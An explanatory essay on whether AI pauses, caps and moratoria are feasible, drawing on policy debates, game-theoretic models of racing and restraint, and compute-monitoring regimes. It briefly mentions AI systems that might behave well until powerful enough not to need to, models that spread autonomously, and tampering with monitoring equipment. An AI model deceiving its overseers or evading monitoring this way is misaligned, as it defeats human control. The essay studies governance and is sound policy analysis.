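The adviser should drop the cap once a failed one is worth less than about −46. The filter also excludes the cap, but it doesn't measure the damage a failure would do, which is the reason for dropping it here. Suppose instead that both powers have agreed to a cap, giving it a 35% chance of working and a 65% chance of failing. It now passes the filter easily. But if a failed cap is worth −50, the proposal's expected value is 35 − 32.5 = 2.5, still less than the reporting law's.

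### The problem of second best

A policy can get closer to the ideal without being an improvement. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. For example, a monopolist whose factory pollutes a river sells less than competing firms would. Breaking up the monopoly would correct one of the market's two faults, but the extra production could make the river dirtier.

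A similar argument appeared in a 2023 debate on pausing AI held by the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) distinguished the ideal pause, which people would impose on the world if they could, from the realistic one, which existing governments would be most likely to adopt. She expected the realistic pause to exempt several countries, and to exempt research on new chips because chips have so many other uses.

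A pause that leaves out chips could create what Belrose and others call a hardware overhang. She assumed that the computing power a given sum buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. After a ten-year pause, developers could buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money, and after twenty years 256 times as much. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI might improve very suddenly, and researchers would have little time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. Lifting it gradually would reduce the problem, but she doubted that governments would manage this, because countries outside the pause would be catching up.

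On these assumptions, halting both training and chip development might be best, while halting training alone might be worse than doing nothing. The effect depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. At the same rate of improvement, a six-month pause would produce an overhang of only about 15%. A plan that also governs chips, such as the Berkeley group's, would avoid much of the problem if its chip controls held.

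Belrose gave other reasons to expect a partial pause to backfire. Researchers who cared least about safety might move to countries without a pause, or work for illegal laboratories that rented computing power abroad. Developers would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, might stagnate because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. The objection about alignment research has weakened since 2023, because a pause today would leave researchers with much more capable models to study. The other objections are predictions that she thought plausible but expected to be partly wrong.

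Redesigning the pause would not satisfy her. In a note added to the essay, she says she would oppose a global pause even if one were possible, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make a permanent worldwide tyranny too likely. Since this objection applies to a successful pause, an adviser who accepts it should give a working cap a much lower value than 100, perhaps a negative one, however likely the cap is.

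The problem of second best means that an adviser has to ask whether each part of a plan would be useful without the others. It does not imply that partial measures usually do harm. The reporting law does well on this test because a government can use information about training runs whether or not a cap follows, but a cap without inspectors does badly because only honest developers would obey it. An adviser who removes the inspections to make a cap easier to pass may therefore turn a proposal with a small chance of doing good into one with a large chance of doing harm.

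### The case for a filter

The most practical argument for filtering out unlikely proposals is that analysts have limited time. An office with five analysts can't estimate the value and chances of two hundred proposals, so it has to discard most of them without a full assessment. A quick judgement that a proposal is hopeless will sometimes be mistaken, but checking every judgement would use up the time the filter was meant to save.

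A discount also requires numbers that nobody has. Hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance of a global cap from a 0.1% chance, but in the example this difference decides whether the campaign is worthwhile. The value of a cap is just as uncertain, and an enthusiast can always raise the estimate. If they claim that a cap would be worth a million, they can justify campaigning for it at odds of one in a hundred thousand, since its expected value would still be 10. A filter protects advisers from such reasoning. They could also protect themselves by checking whether the recommendation changes across a range of estimates, although that takes time too.

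Brookings, a think tank in Washington, published a commentary against the six-month pause that an open letter had proposed in 2023. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* contains several objections that people might all describe as infeasibility, but they bear on advice in different ways:

- No American agency clearly had the authority to order a moratorium, and opponents would challenge one in court immediately, even if Congress had passed it. This lowers the chance of success.
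- The government lacked the staff and technology to check compliance, so it would have to rely on companies to certify that they were obeying. This makes a half-working moratorium more likely.
- Legislators would struggle to define which models were too large, and to agree on what should happen when the six months ended. These are problems for whoever drafts the proposal, and a better draft might solve them.
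- A moratorium would delay benefits in medicine, education and access to legal services. This lowers the value of a moratorium that works perfectly.
- Other countries would carry on. This is a reason to seek an international agreement as well as a reason to give up.

Only the point about authority and the courts gives much direct support to excluding unlikely proposals, and excluding them would also discard the information in the other points. Brookings was discussing a moratorium in one country, enforced through companies' reports on themselves, so its doubts about enforcement don't automatically apply to a treaty with inspectors.

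Another argument is that advisers who keep recommending hopeless proposals lose credibility, so officials stop listening to their modest ones. Floridi (2026), a philosopher at Yale, makes a related argument about international statements on AI in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*. Twenty-eight governments signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley in 2023. Similar statements followed at Seoul and Paris, and eighty-eight countries and organisations adopted another at New Delhi in 2026. None had any means of enforcement. Floridi compares them to a currency that loses value as the central bank prints more of it. He argues that companies and officials learn that nothing happens after a declaration, so they take less notice of the next one, even though the dangers it describes are real.

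The declarations also have political drawbacks. Campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles, and governments can answer demands for binding rules by saying they are already dealing with the matter. Floridi calls this the governance illusion. He thinks the illusion does the most harm to the people most exposed to harm from AI, because they have the least power to protect themselves in other ways.

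Floridi's argument supports caution about empty proposals, but it doesn't support excluding proposals that are unlikely to be adopted. Governments can easily sign a declaration that binds nobody, so an office that recommended only what they were likely to accept would tend to produce more of the statements he complains about. His evidence is also limited. He relies on parallels with corporate self-regulation and human rights treaties, and on psychological research showing that people respond less to repeated warnings when nothing follows, but he does not measure whether governments now take AI declarations less seriously than they did in 2023.

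He recommends strengthening institutions rather than adding principles, so that at least one institution has the authority to act, can combine different kinds of expertise, and can impose credible consequences. He thinks narrow agreements on catastrophic risks are more feasible than a comprehensive framework, because even rival powers want to avoid catastrophe. This is a good argument for prioritizing existing regulators and laws, which need less new political support than a global cap. But the reason to prioritize them is what they could achieve, and an adviser can do that and still consider a cap.

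### Proposals that change what is feasible

Excluding unlikely proposals treats their chances as fixed when the advice is given. Gilabert thinks this risks what he calls conservative realism, in which people accept a bad situation because they treat things they could change as permanent. He is equally worried about naive idealism, the pursuit of good outcomes with almost no chance of success. He proposes a dynamic duty to expand what is feasible. For example, a government that can't yet verify compliance with a cap might have to pay for research on verification.

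Dynamic duties affect the value of other proposals on the adviser's list. Suppose passing the reporting law would raise the cap's chance of being adopted later from 7% to 12%, because officials would learn where the large training runs take place. Those five percentage points are worth 5, the same as the law's direct benefit. Since the law has a 60% chance of passing, its expected value rises from 3 to 6. An adviser who had already crossed the cap off the list would miss half the law's value. She might also draft the law badly, for example by leaving out the chip counts that inspectors would later need. Once the law had passed, the cap's 12% chance would be high enough to satisfy the filter that had removed it.

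In *What's in a Pause?*, part of the same forum debate, Manheim (2023) proposed a similar redesign. He accepted that an immediate pause was hopeless because nobody could monitor or enforce one. He also argued that a halt by a single company or country would not be credible and would give an advantage to the least responsible developers. He therefore recommended that governments start with what they could already do: require developers to register large models, enforce existing laws against the misuse of AI, clarify who had the authority to ban a model, and set a timetable for an international moratorium.

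The boldest part of his plan was for every country to pass a law at once that would, from 2025, ban the training or use of any model larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. The delay would give governments time to create the regulator. None existed when 2025 began, so the redesigned proposal also failed on its original schedule. Still, registration and clearer legal authority would be useful even without a moratorium, so most of the plan passes the second-best test.

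Manheim called a voluntary six-month pause a distraction, but he also thought the demand for one had begun to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable. If so, an unlikely proposal can be worth making because it makes other proposals more acceptable. He offered no measurements, and an unlikely proposal can also make others less likely to succeed. In the invented example, the campaign for the cap lowered the reporting law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. If the same campaign had made the law look moderate and raised its chance to 70%, the adviser would have had a reason to support the campaign even if the cap had no chance.

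Forecasts can also change what is feasible, since governments that expect each other to refuse an agreement may not propose one. Waiting is risky too, because a government's capacity to restrain AI may shrink while it prepares.

Gilabert gives an example in which even a very small chance creates an obligation. A psychopath will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck at the first attempt. Your chance is about 1.9% (1 in 52), and nobody would say you can draw that card at will, but you still ought to try. A filter that excluded options with less than a 10% chance of success would rule out drawing. The example is persuasive partly because you lose nothing by drawing and have no other way to save your son. A campaign for a cap uses money and attention that could go to other measures, and its partial success could be harmful. A small chance of success is enough to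 keep the proposal under consideration, but whether to pursue it depends on these drawbacks.

Dynamic duties are easy to pretend to fulfil. A government could fund research on verification for twenty years and claim throughout that it was making a cap more feasible. Floridi distinguishes soft law that leads to binding rules from soft law that replaces them, and lists four signs of the first kind: an expiry or review date, a timetable for a binding instrument, duties for identifiable parties, and monitoring or reporting. He says a declaration with none of these is almost certainly a replacement for binding rules, though one with all four may still fail. An adviser could apply the same test to a research programme that is supposed to prepare for a cap.

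### How far to go in building support for a ban

If a ban is infeasible because it lacks political support, a duty to make it feasible might seem to include a duty to build that support. A dispute in the journal *Philosophy of AI* is about which ways of building support are effective and which are wrong.

The discussion began with Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories*, a paper on how humanity might survive the development of very powerful AI. In one scenario, which they call a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI more capable. The three philosophers recognise that this would take worldwide agreement, even though each party has an interest in continuing. They suggest that people who favour a ban should be ready to use AI accidents, when they happen, to persuade governments to adopt one. They also argue that preventing small accidents could backfire,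 because a public that never sees any harm may become complacent.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that this strategy is ethical, because it makes serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never happen and might turn out to be unnecessary. They also doubt that it would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fault they had since fixed, and a very large accident might come too late. The most dangerous systems might give no warning, because they could behave well until they were powerful enough not to need to.

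Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger about unemployment instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, trade unions and small businesses might demand a ban, and governments would find them harder to ignore than a few safety researchers. The anger would have to build quickly, because gradual job losses give workers time to adapt and governments time to placate them. Sterri and Skjelbred accept an uncomfortable implication of this strategy, which is that supporters of a ban might, in the short run, have to favour faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

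They admit that this is "ethically dubious". Mass unemployment could also increase terrorism, bring authoritarian governments to power, or make war more likely, any of which might make a ban harder to achieve. They argue that societies usually allow firms to replace workers with machines because nearly everyone benefits in the long run, whereas using accidents is closer to terrorism. But this defence does not fit their plan very well. The usual justification assumes that automation continues and eventually brings its benefits, while they plan to let workers lose their jobs and then stop automation.

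In *Responses to Critics* (2025), Cappelen and colleagues reply that their proposal does not support causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally important sense. They say they only want people to work hard on turning an accident into effective policy once it has happened. They also question whether unrest would produce a ban. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in England, failed, and labour unrest has usually only delayed change. The best counterexample they offer is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest also tends to stop at national borders, so a European ban would leave the United States and China free to move ahead. And the more an economy depends on AI, the harder AI is to give up, so rapid automation might weaken the case for a ban as fast as it built support for one. They say they don't know how to weigh this dependence against the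 extra support, and neither side has tested its view with data.

The automation plan has another problem, which its authors partly acknowledge. People who had encouraged automation would not be convincing leaders of a movement against it, so one group would have to speed it up while another organised the workers. The plan might fail if the public found out. It would also fail Cohen's test, because its supporters could hardly explain to a worker who had lost his job that they had opposed his unemployment benefits to make him angrier.

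This case also shows a limit of the discount. In the invented example, each percentage point added to the cap's chance is worth 1, so an adviser who looked only at expected value would accept any harm to workers that she valued at less than 1 per point gained. Most people think that some methods are wrong even when their expected benefits exceed their harms. An adviser who agrees can reject the automation plan without estimating its chances, and can still recommend a ban.

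## What game-theoretic models say about mutual restraint

Many forecasts that a global cap or moratorium would fail rest on the claim that each power gains by racing whatever the other does, so no agreement can hold. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test whether this claim follows from the stakes. The answer depends on which of two games the powers are playing.

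### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two powers must each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each power does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each power prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and prefers to race if the other races. The game has two stable outcomes: both powers restrain themselves, or both race. In either case, neither power would gain by changing only its own choice.

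The claim that a rival "will never stop" means different things in a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would continue even if it were certain that we had stopped, so it will stop only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing. In an assurance game, the rival continues because it expects us to continue, and it would stop if it expected us to stop too. Wiens's example of the breakdown of economic cooperation between the world wars has this structure.

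Racing is a stable outcome in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so we can't tell which game two powers are in just by watching them race. A better test would be how one power behaves when it has good reason to believe the other has stopped.

### Carlsmith's example

Carlsmith describes a race to superintelligence as it might look to one country. If the country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise it dominates the world order that follows. If its rival builds first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival dominates. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the order that follows is somewhere between one country's dominance and the other's.

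Carlsmith does not say how much the country values each order, so the values here are only illustrative: 1 for its own order, 0.4 for the rival's, 0.7 for a shared order and 0 for extinction. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains itself | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.5 × 0.50) + (0.5 × 0.16) = 0.33 |

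The country does better to restrain itself if the rival does (0.63 versus 0.50) and to rush if the rival rushes (0.33 versus 0.16). If the rival sees its own position in the same way, this is an assurance game. The country doesn't need to be altruistic to prefer restraint, because dominance isn't worth the 40 percentage points that rushing would add to the risk of extinction.

The result depends on how much the country values the shared order. If the shared order is worth less than about 0.56, the country gains by rushing even when the rival restrains itself, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Below about 0.37, the country prefers a race to mutual restraint, so it would not want an agreement. The result also depends on how much restraint reduces the risk of extinction. With the shared order still worth 0.7, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if mutual restraint leaves that risk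 above about 29%.

Carlsmith also points out that mutual restraint could be the only stable outcome if two rushed projects are much more dangerous than one. In the example, the risk when both rush is 55%, and it would have to exceed about 77% before the country preferred to restrain itself while its rival rushed.

Beliefs about the risk matter as much as values. A government that sees no risk of extinction gets a payoff of 1 by rushing against a restrained rival and only 0.7 by joining in the restraint. It also gets 0.7 on average if both rush, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement. Carlsmith thinks a player like this can make the situation worse than either game. If the other government takes the danger seriously but knows its rival doesn't, it still does best by rushing.

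### Expectations and promises

In an assurance game, each country has to judge how likely the other is to restrain itself. A country with the values above should restrain itself only if it puts that chance above about 57%. Two countries with these values could therefore act differently if one puts the chance at 50% and the other at 65%.

This is why Carlsmith warns that predictions of defection can be self-fulfilling. Suppose each government is 65% confident that the other will hold back, which is enough for both to do so. A minister in one government then announces that the rival will obviously cheat and that their own country must press ahead. The rival's confidence drops to 50%, so it races, and the minister's prediction comes true partly because the minister made it.

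A player may be willing to stop if the others do. Anthropic's statement about pausing if others verifiably did is an example. If every developer takes this position but none stops first, they could all stop by signing an agreement that takes effect only once everyone has signed.

However, a player can claim to be willing to stop if the other does without meaning it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains when the other stops, so each has a reason to promise restraint and then race. In Carlsmith's example, too, a country that has already decided to rush gets 0.50 if its rival holds back and 0.33 if it doesn't, so it benefits if the rival believes its promise of restraint. Promises are therefore weak evidence of which game a player is in. An action that would harm a cheat is stronger evidence, such as admitting foreign inspectors to one's own data centres before asking for access to other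 countries'.

In an assurance game, mutual restraint may be highly feasible for the two powers together, because neither would want to abandon it once it had begun. It may still be much less feasible for either power alone, as with the invented ten-year cap.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a state would pause for selfish reasons. It responds to critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a moratorium would hand "an enormous advantage to China".

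The model has two states. Each acts as a single agent and chooses once between pausing and racing. A state that safely gets superintelligence first receives 1. The other receives 1 minus the winner's advantage, so it receives nothing if the winner takes all. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, which imposes a loss, C, on both states. C can be greater than 1, because a catastrophe might be worse than victory is good. Racing improves a state's chance of winning. Under the main settings, a state that races against an equally capable state that pauses wins about 82% of the time.

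For equally capable states, the formulas give two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it does best to pause even if its rival races.

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage reduced to 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
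| Winner takes all, but luck matters more to who wins | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the first row, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each would pause whatever it expected the other to do. If the prize is smaller or the race is less predictable, a less severe catastrophe is enough to make pausing attractive.

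Unequal states can have different best replies. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if the other state races, because it will probably win anyway and does not want to cause a catastrophe. The weaker state races even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Proof that the leader had paused would not change the weaker state's choice.

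The model is more favourable to pausing than it first appears, because it assumes that when both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence with no risk of losing control. A real moratorium might end before anyone knew how to make such a system safe. If a 5% risk remained after a pause, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. The 15% risk from racing is also uncertain, since Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers' opinions.

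They argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing public statements by experts, opinion polls, the Bletchley declaration and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is evidence that more people are worried, but it doesn't measure C. A government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still think that losing to its rival would be worse. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment levels and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to bring more benefit than harm, and adds that the model does not predict a pause.

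The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither fact weakens its main point, because anyone can check the algebra. The claim that racing always serves a state's interest depends on an assumption about how bad a catastrophe would be, and people who make the claim often do not state that assumption.

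### Companies that care only about profit

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change their speed of development at any time. A company earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's improve. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and whenever the leading company gets ahead of it, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

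With one set of numbers, a company that races instead of pacing adds 1 to the growth rate of its profits if its rival's speed stays the same. If both race, each adds only 0.5, because each loses business as the other improves. Suppose that the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. The results are then as follows:

- If the risk is below 0.5, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
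- If the risk is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If the risk is above 1, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

The middle range works like an assurance game. Below it, each company earns more when both race than when both pace, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and have no reason to want an agreement. The public might want one very much, since the companies in the model count a disaster only as lost profit, not as harm to everyone else. Such companies might never stop racing. Better communication between them wouldn't change that, but a law that made them bear more of the harm might. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if companies take social losses into account.

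In the middle range, pacing can last because each company expects that if it speeds up, the other will start racing. That threat works only if the other company notices the speedup. AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell, so a company could build up a lead before its rival knew. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay in noticing to their model, pacing in the middle range lasts only if the delay is short enough, though at high risk it lasts whatever the delay. Companies that wanted to pace would therefore have a selfish reason to disclose their internal models, as long as their rivals did the same.

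### How compute growth shortens the time to react

Two powers in a prisoner's dilemma can keep an agreement if each is likely enough to catch the other cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives an example in which each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other pauses gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and the other gets 0.6. If the cheating is caught in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get 1.0.

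Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average about 2.5. Enough inspection therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which neither country gains by cheating while the other complies, but both would still race if each expected the other to.

Inspectors have less time to detect a secret project as a pause goes on. In the paper's example, one country is six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower learns a lot from the leader's advances, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. But the paper also assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later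 catches up faster and inspectors have to work harder to detect it in time.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Since racing is worth 1.0, both countries prefer the agreement until month 18.9. After that, inspection could still deter cheating but would cost more than the agreement is worth to them. If inspection were half the price, the agreement would remain worthwhile until month 31.8, and at twice the price it would never be worthwhile. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after catching the other cheating, the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If both countries also committed to the same safety research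 and could check that the other was doing it, the limit would rise to month 25.5.

When rivals are closer, the follower needs less time to catch up. If it had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, which is too short for an agreement to begin at the original price of inspection.

The figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last, because the paper chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of inspection for illustration. It acknowledges that there is no evidence on how much the countries value survival and strategic control. It also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it, even though in the same example the original leader can restart and still reach the most advanced level first. A 32% chance of being caught may be enough to make cheating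 not worth the risk, but cheating would still succeed 68% of the time, and a government worried about its survival would probably demand a much higher chance of detection before it signed.

Carlsmith describes a related problem with research on algorithms, which is harder to monitor than compute. Two countries might keep to a limit on chips while each suspected the other of secretly looking for better training methods. They would then face the original game again over algorithms. If the methods kept improving, the limit on chips would eventually stop holding either country back, and expecting this could make each more likely to cheat early or refuse to sign.

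### Whether a pause lowers the risk

A mutual pause is attractive in these games only if it makes the world safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the paper on agreements, examines when it does. In its model, running an existing AI system is dangerous for as long as it runs, and building a stronger one adds danger with each advance. A pause stops the danger from new advances, prolongs the danger from existing systems, and gives safety researchers more time.

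An extra month of pausing lowers total risk if a month of safety research removes more future risk than running the current model for another month adds. Gan tests this in a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. In that scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months to go from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way.

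Gan adds up the danger of each month to get a total, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of about 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75%. At the start, a month of safety research removes 0.119 from H, while a month of waiting adds only 0.002. Near the end, the current model is already very dangerous, and little development remains for research to make safer. From about month 16, an ordinary pause raises the total risk. A government that waited for clear signs of danger before pausing might therefore wait too long.

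In Gan's model, a pause that starts early enough lowers the risk of catastrophe even if safety research achieves nothing. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so developers afterwards move through the later stages faster and spend less time running dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points in this case, but one that starts after month 12.8 raises it.

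A lasting slowdown does worse than an early pause in this case. If a rule limited research on new capabilities to 7.7% of a developer's compute throughout, instead of the usual 50%, developers would spend longer at every dangerous level, and the chance of catastrophe would rise by 5.4 percentage points.

Gan's finding that catching up quickly is beneficial contradicts Belrose's warning about a hardware overhang. To get this result, Gan assumes that the danger of an advance depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. He accepts that catching up could make a pause backfire if rapid progress is disproportionately dangerous. Neither he nor Belrose has data that would settle the question.

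Gan also studies a risk ceiling, a limit on the danger that developers may create in any month. The AI Futures Project has suggested 1% a month for each company. Gan asks whether a government could promise both that it would keep to a similar ceiling and that no advance would arrive more than 12 months late, since a longer delay might let a foreign rival overtake.

Without safety research, the danger of running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If developers devoted all their compute to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17. They have 30 months, but they also need compute to build the model. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises. If it were at least 69% as productive, developers could keep both by spending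 the first year entirely on safety, then resuming development while still giving all their spare compute to safety. Under that plan, customers would get almost nothing for 30 months. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

If safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by less than 57%, the pair of promises would fail even if every developer willingly kept them. This is a stricter sense of infeasibility than most critics of AI proposals have in mind. But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces that risk, so the real figure could be above or below 57%.

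### Beliefs, values and divided governments

An analyst can use a model to work out which game follows from a given set of beliefs and values, but has to find out separately what the players actually believe. The 50%, 60% and 10% in Carlsmith's example are one imaginary country's estimates. To apply the example to the United States and China, an analyst would need to know how likely each government thinks extinction is, and what each thinks the other's estimate is. Governments rarely publish such estimates and have reasons to distort them. A government may exaggerate the danger to get its rival to slow down, or play it down to attract investment.

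How much a government values a shared order is just as hard to observe. A government that values it at 0.7 is in a different game from one that values it at 0.5, and analysts cannot get such a number from surveys or speeches. They could try to infer it from conduct, but a government may race because it places little value on a shared order or because it expects its rival to race.

The models of states also treat each government as one agent. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation, because parties and officials compete with each other, and a four-year election cycle gives American politicians reasons to make short-term choices that harm the country. Suppose a shared order is worth 0.7 to a country but only 0.5 to its president, whose opponents would call any agreement a surrender. Restraint is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the president and rushing is worth 0.50, so the president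 rushes even if the rival has stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma, although the country's own payoffs are those of an assurance game.

Political divisions can also keep a pause in place, since a president who wants to abandon it may find that the legislature has written it into law. But a rival that trusts the president may still worry about the next president, or about a military laboratory that the current one doesn't fully control. With the values used above, the rival needs to be more than 57% confident that everyone who could restart the race will hold back.

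## What engineering studies say about enforcing limits

In the models of mutual restraint, each government has some chance of finding out whether the other has stopped. That chance depends on engineering, because someone has to find the training runs, measure them and stop the ones that break the rules. A limit that nobody could enforce would be infeasible in a stronger sense than one that governments dislike.

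### Why hardware is the usual point of control

Developers build an AI model from data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy and store data and algorithms, so most proposals try to control computing power. Sastry and colleagues set out the standard case for this in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises that case as three properties of computing power. Inspectors can detect it, because a large training run needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can withhold it through export controls and licences. They can also measure it in FLOP, which roughly indicates how capable the resulting model will be.

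Limits are also easier to enforce because few companies can make the chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, sells all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors.

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory are better places to restrict AI chip production than advanced logic dies, the parts that do the calculating, because a restriction there would affect few other products. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, reports that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

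Some laws already use compute as a trigger. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order required reports above 10^26 FLOP until it was revoked in January 2025. Ansari notes that these rules relied on developers' own figures, and that neither government had an independent technical way to check them. The rules show that a government can collect reports from willing companies, but a treaty between rivals would need much more than that.

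### The regime in *The Closing Window*

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI in a few years' time would still be able to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours an international halt. He describes a regime with six parts:

1. States set a threshold of training compute and prohibit runs above it.
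2. Owners move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres.
3. Monitoring equipment checks that the chips are not doing prohibited training and that nobody has tampered with them.
4. Governments track chip production closely, so that new chips go only to monitored data centres.
5. They restrict research that would undermine the threshold, such as work on getting more general capability from the same compute.
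6. Each state enforces these rules at home and lets other states verify that it does.

The parts depend on one another. A threshold is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, and a census of existing chips soon goes out of date if factories can sell new ones to anyone. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some limits on research.

People could still use existing models under this regime, which makes it much less disruptive than switching the chips off. Barnett allows this because he assumes that existing models are not "catastrophically dangerous". He defines the term broadly to include models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A model able to automate AI research would therefore count as catastrophically dangerous, even if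 it were harmless in every other way.

Restraint would become much harder once a model has been trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few can run it. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about a terabyte for the largest open models, so they fit on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines, and a government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Barnett concludes that states should stop anyone from training such models.

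Much milder policies would need the same equipment. To be highly confident that developers are going slower or using particular safety techniques, a government also has to know what they are training. Any technical objection to monitoring a moratorium therefore applies to monitoring Amodei's speed limit too, but not to rules that rely on lawsuits after the event. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, similarly argue that the capacities authorities need depend on the risks they face.

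### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make the regime unworkable or much more expensive, and judges how hard each would be to reverse. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new methods that need far less training compute, and the development, public release and autonomous spread of a dangerous model. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips, training methods that work across many small sites, and society's growing dependence on AI. Four look reversible. Three of these are political, namely the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection, and a lack of credible penalties, and the fourth is successful tampering with the monitoring equipment.

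This ranking is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for better politics. Critics of AI proposals usually say that the major powers would never admit inspectors, and Barnett agrees that today's leaders are unlikely to. Leaders can change their minds, but if that takes ten years, the regime may no longer work, because training methods that become known in the meantime will stay known.

He does not say how long they have. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until its developer trains it, so governments might learn only afterwards that they had passed a point of no return. The trends he cites as evidence make it fairly clear that the option is disappearing, but not when it will be gone. Smuggling and legal sales are spreading chips to more places, researchers keep publishing better methods for training across separate sites,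 and AI companies are trying to automate their own research.

The supply chain will probably stay concentrated for longer than the other conditions last. New chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature, and Barnett considers it much easier to track new production than to find chips that have already been sold. Research is harder to judge. Few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. That obstacle would disappear if AI systems took over the research.

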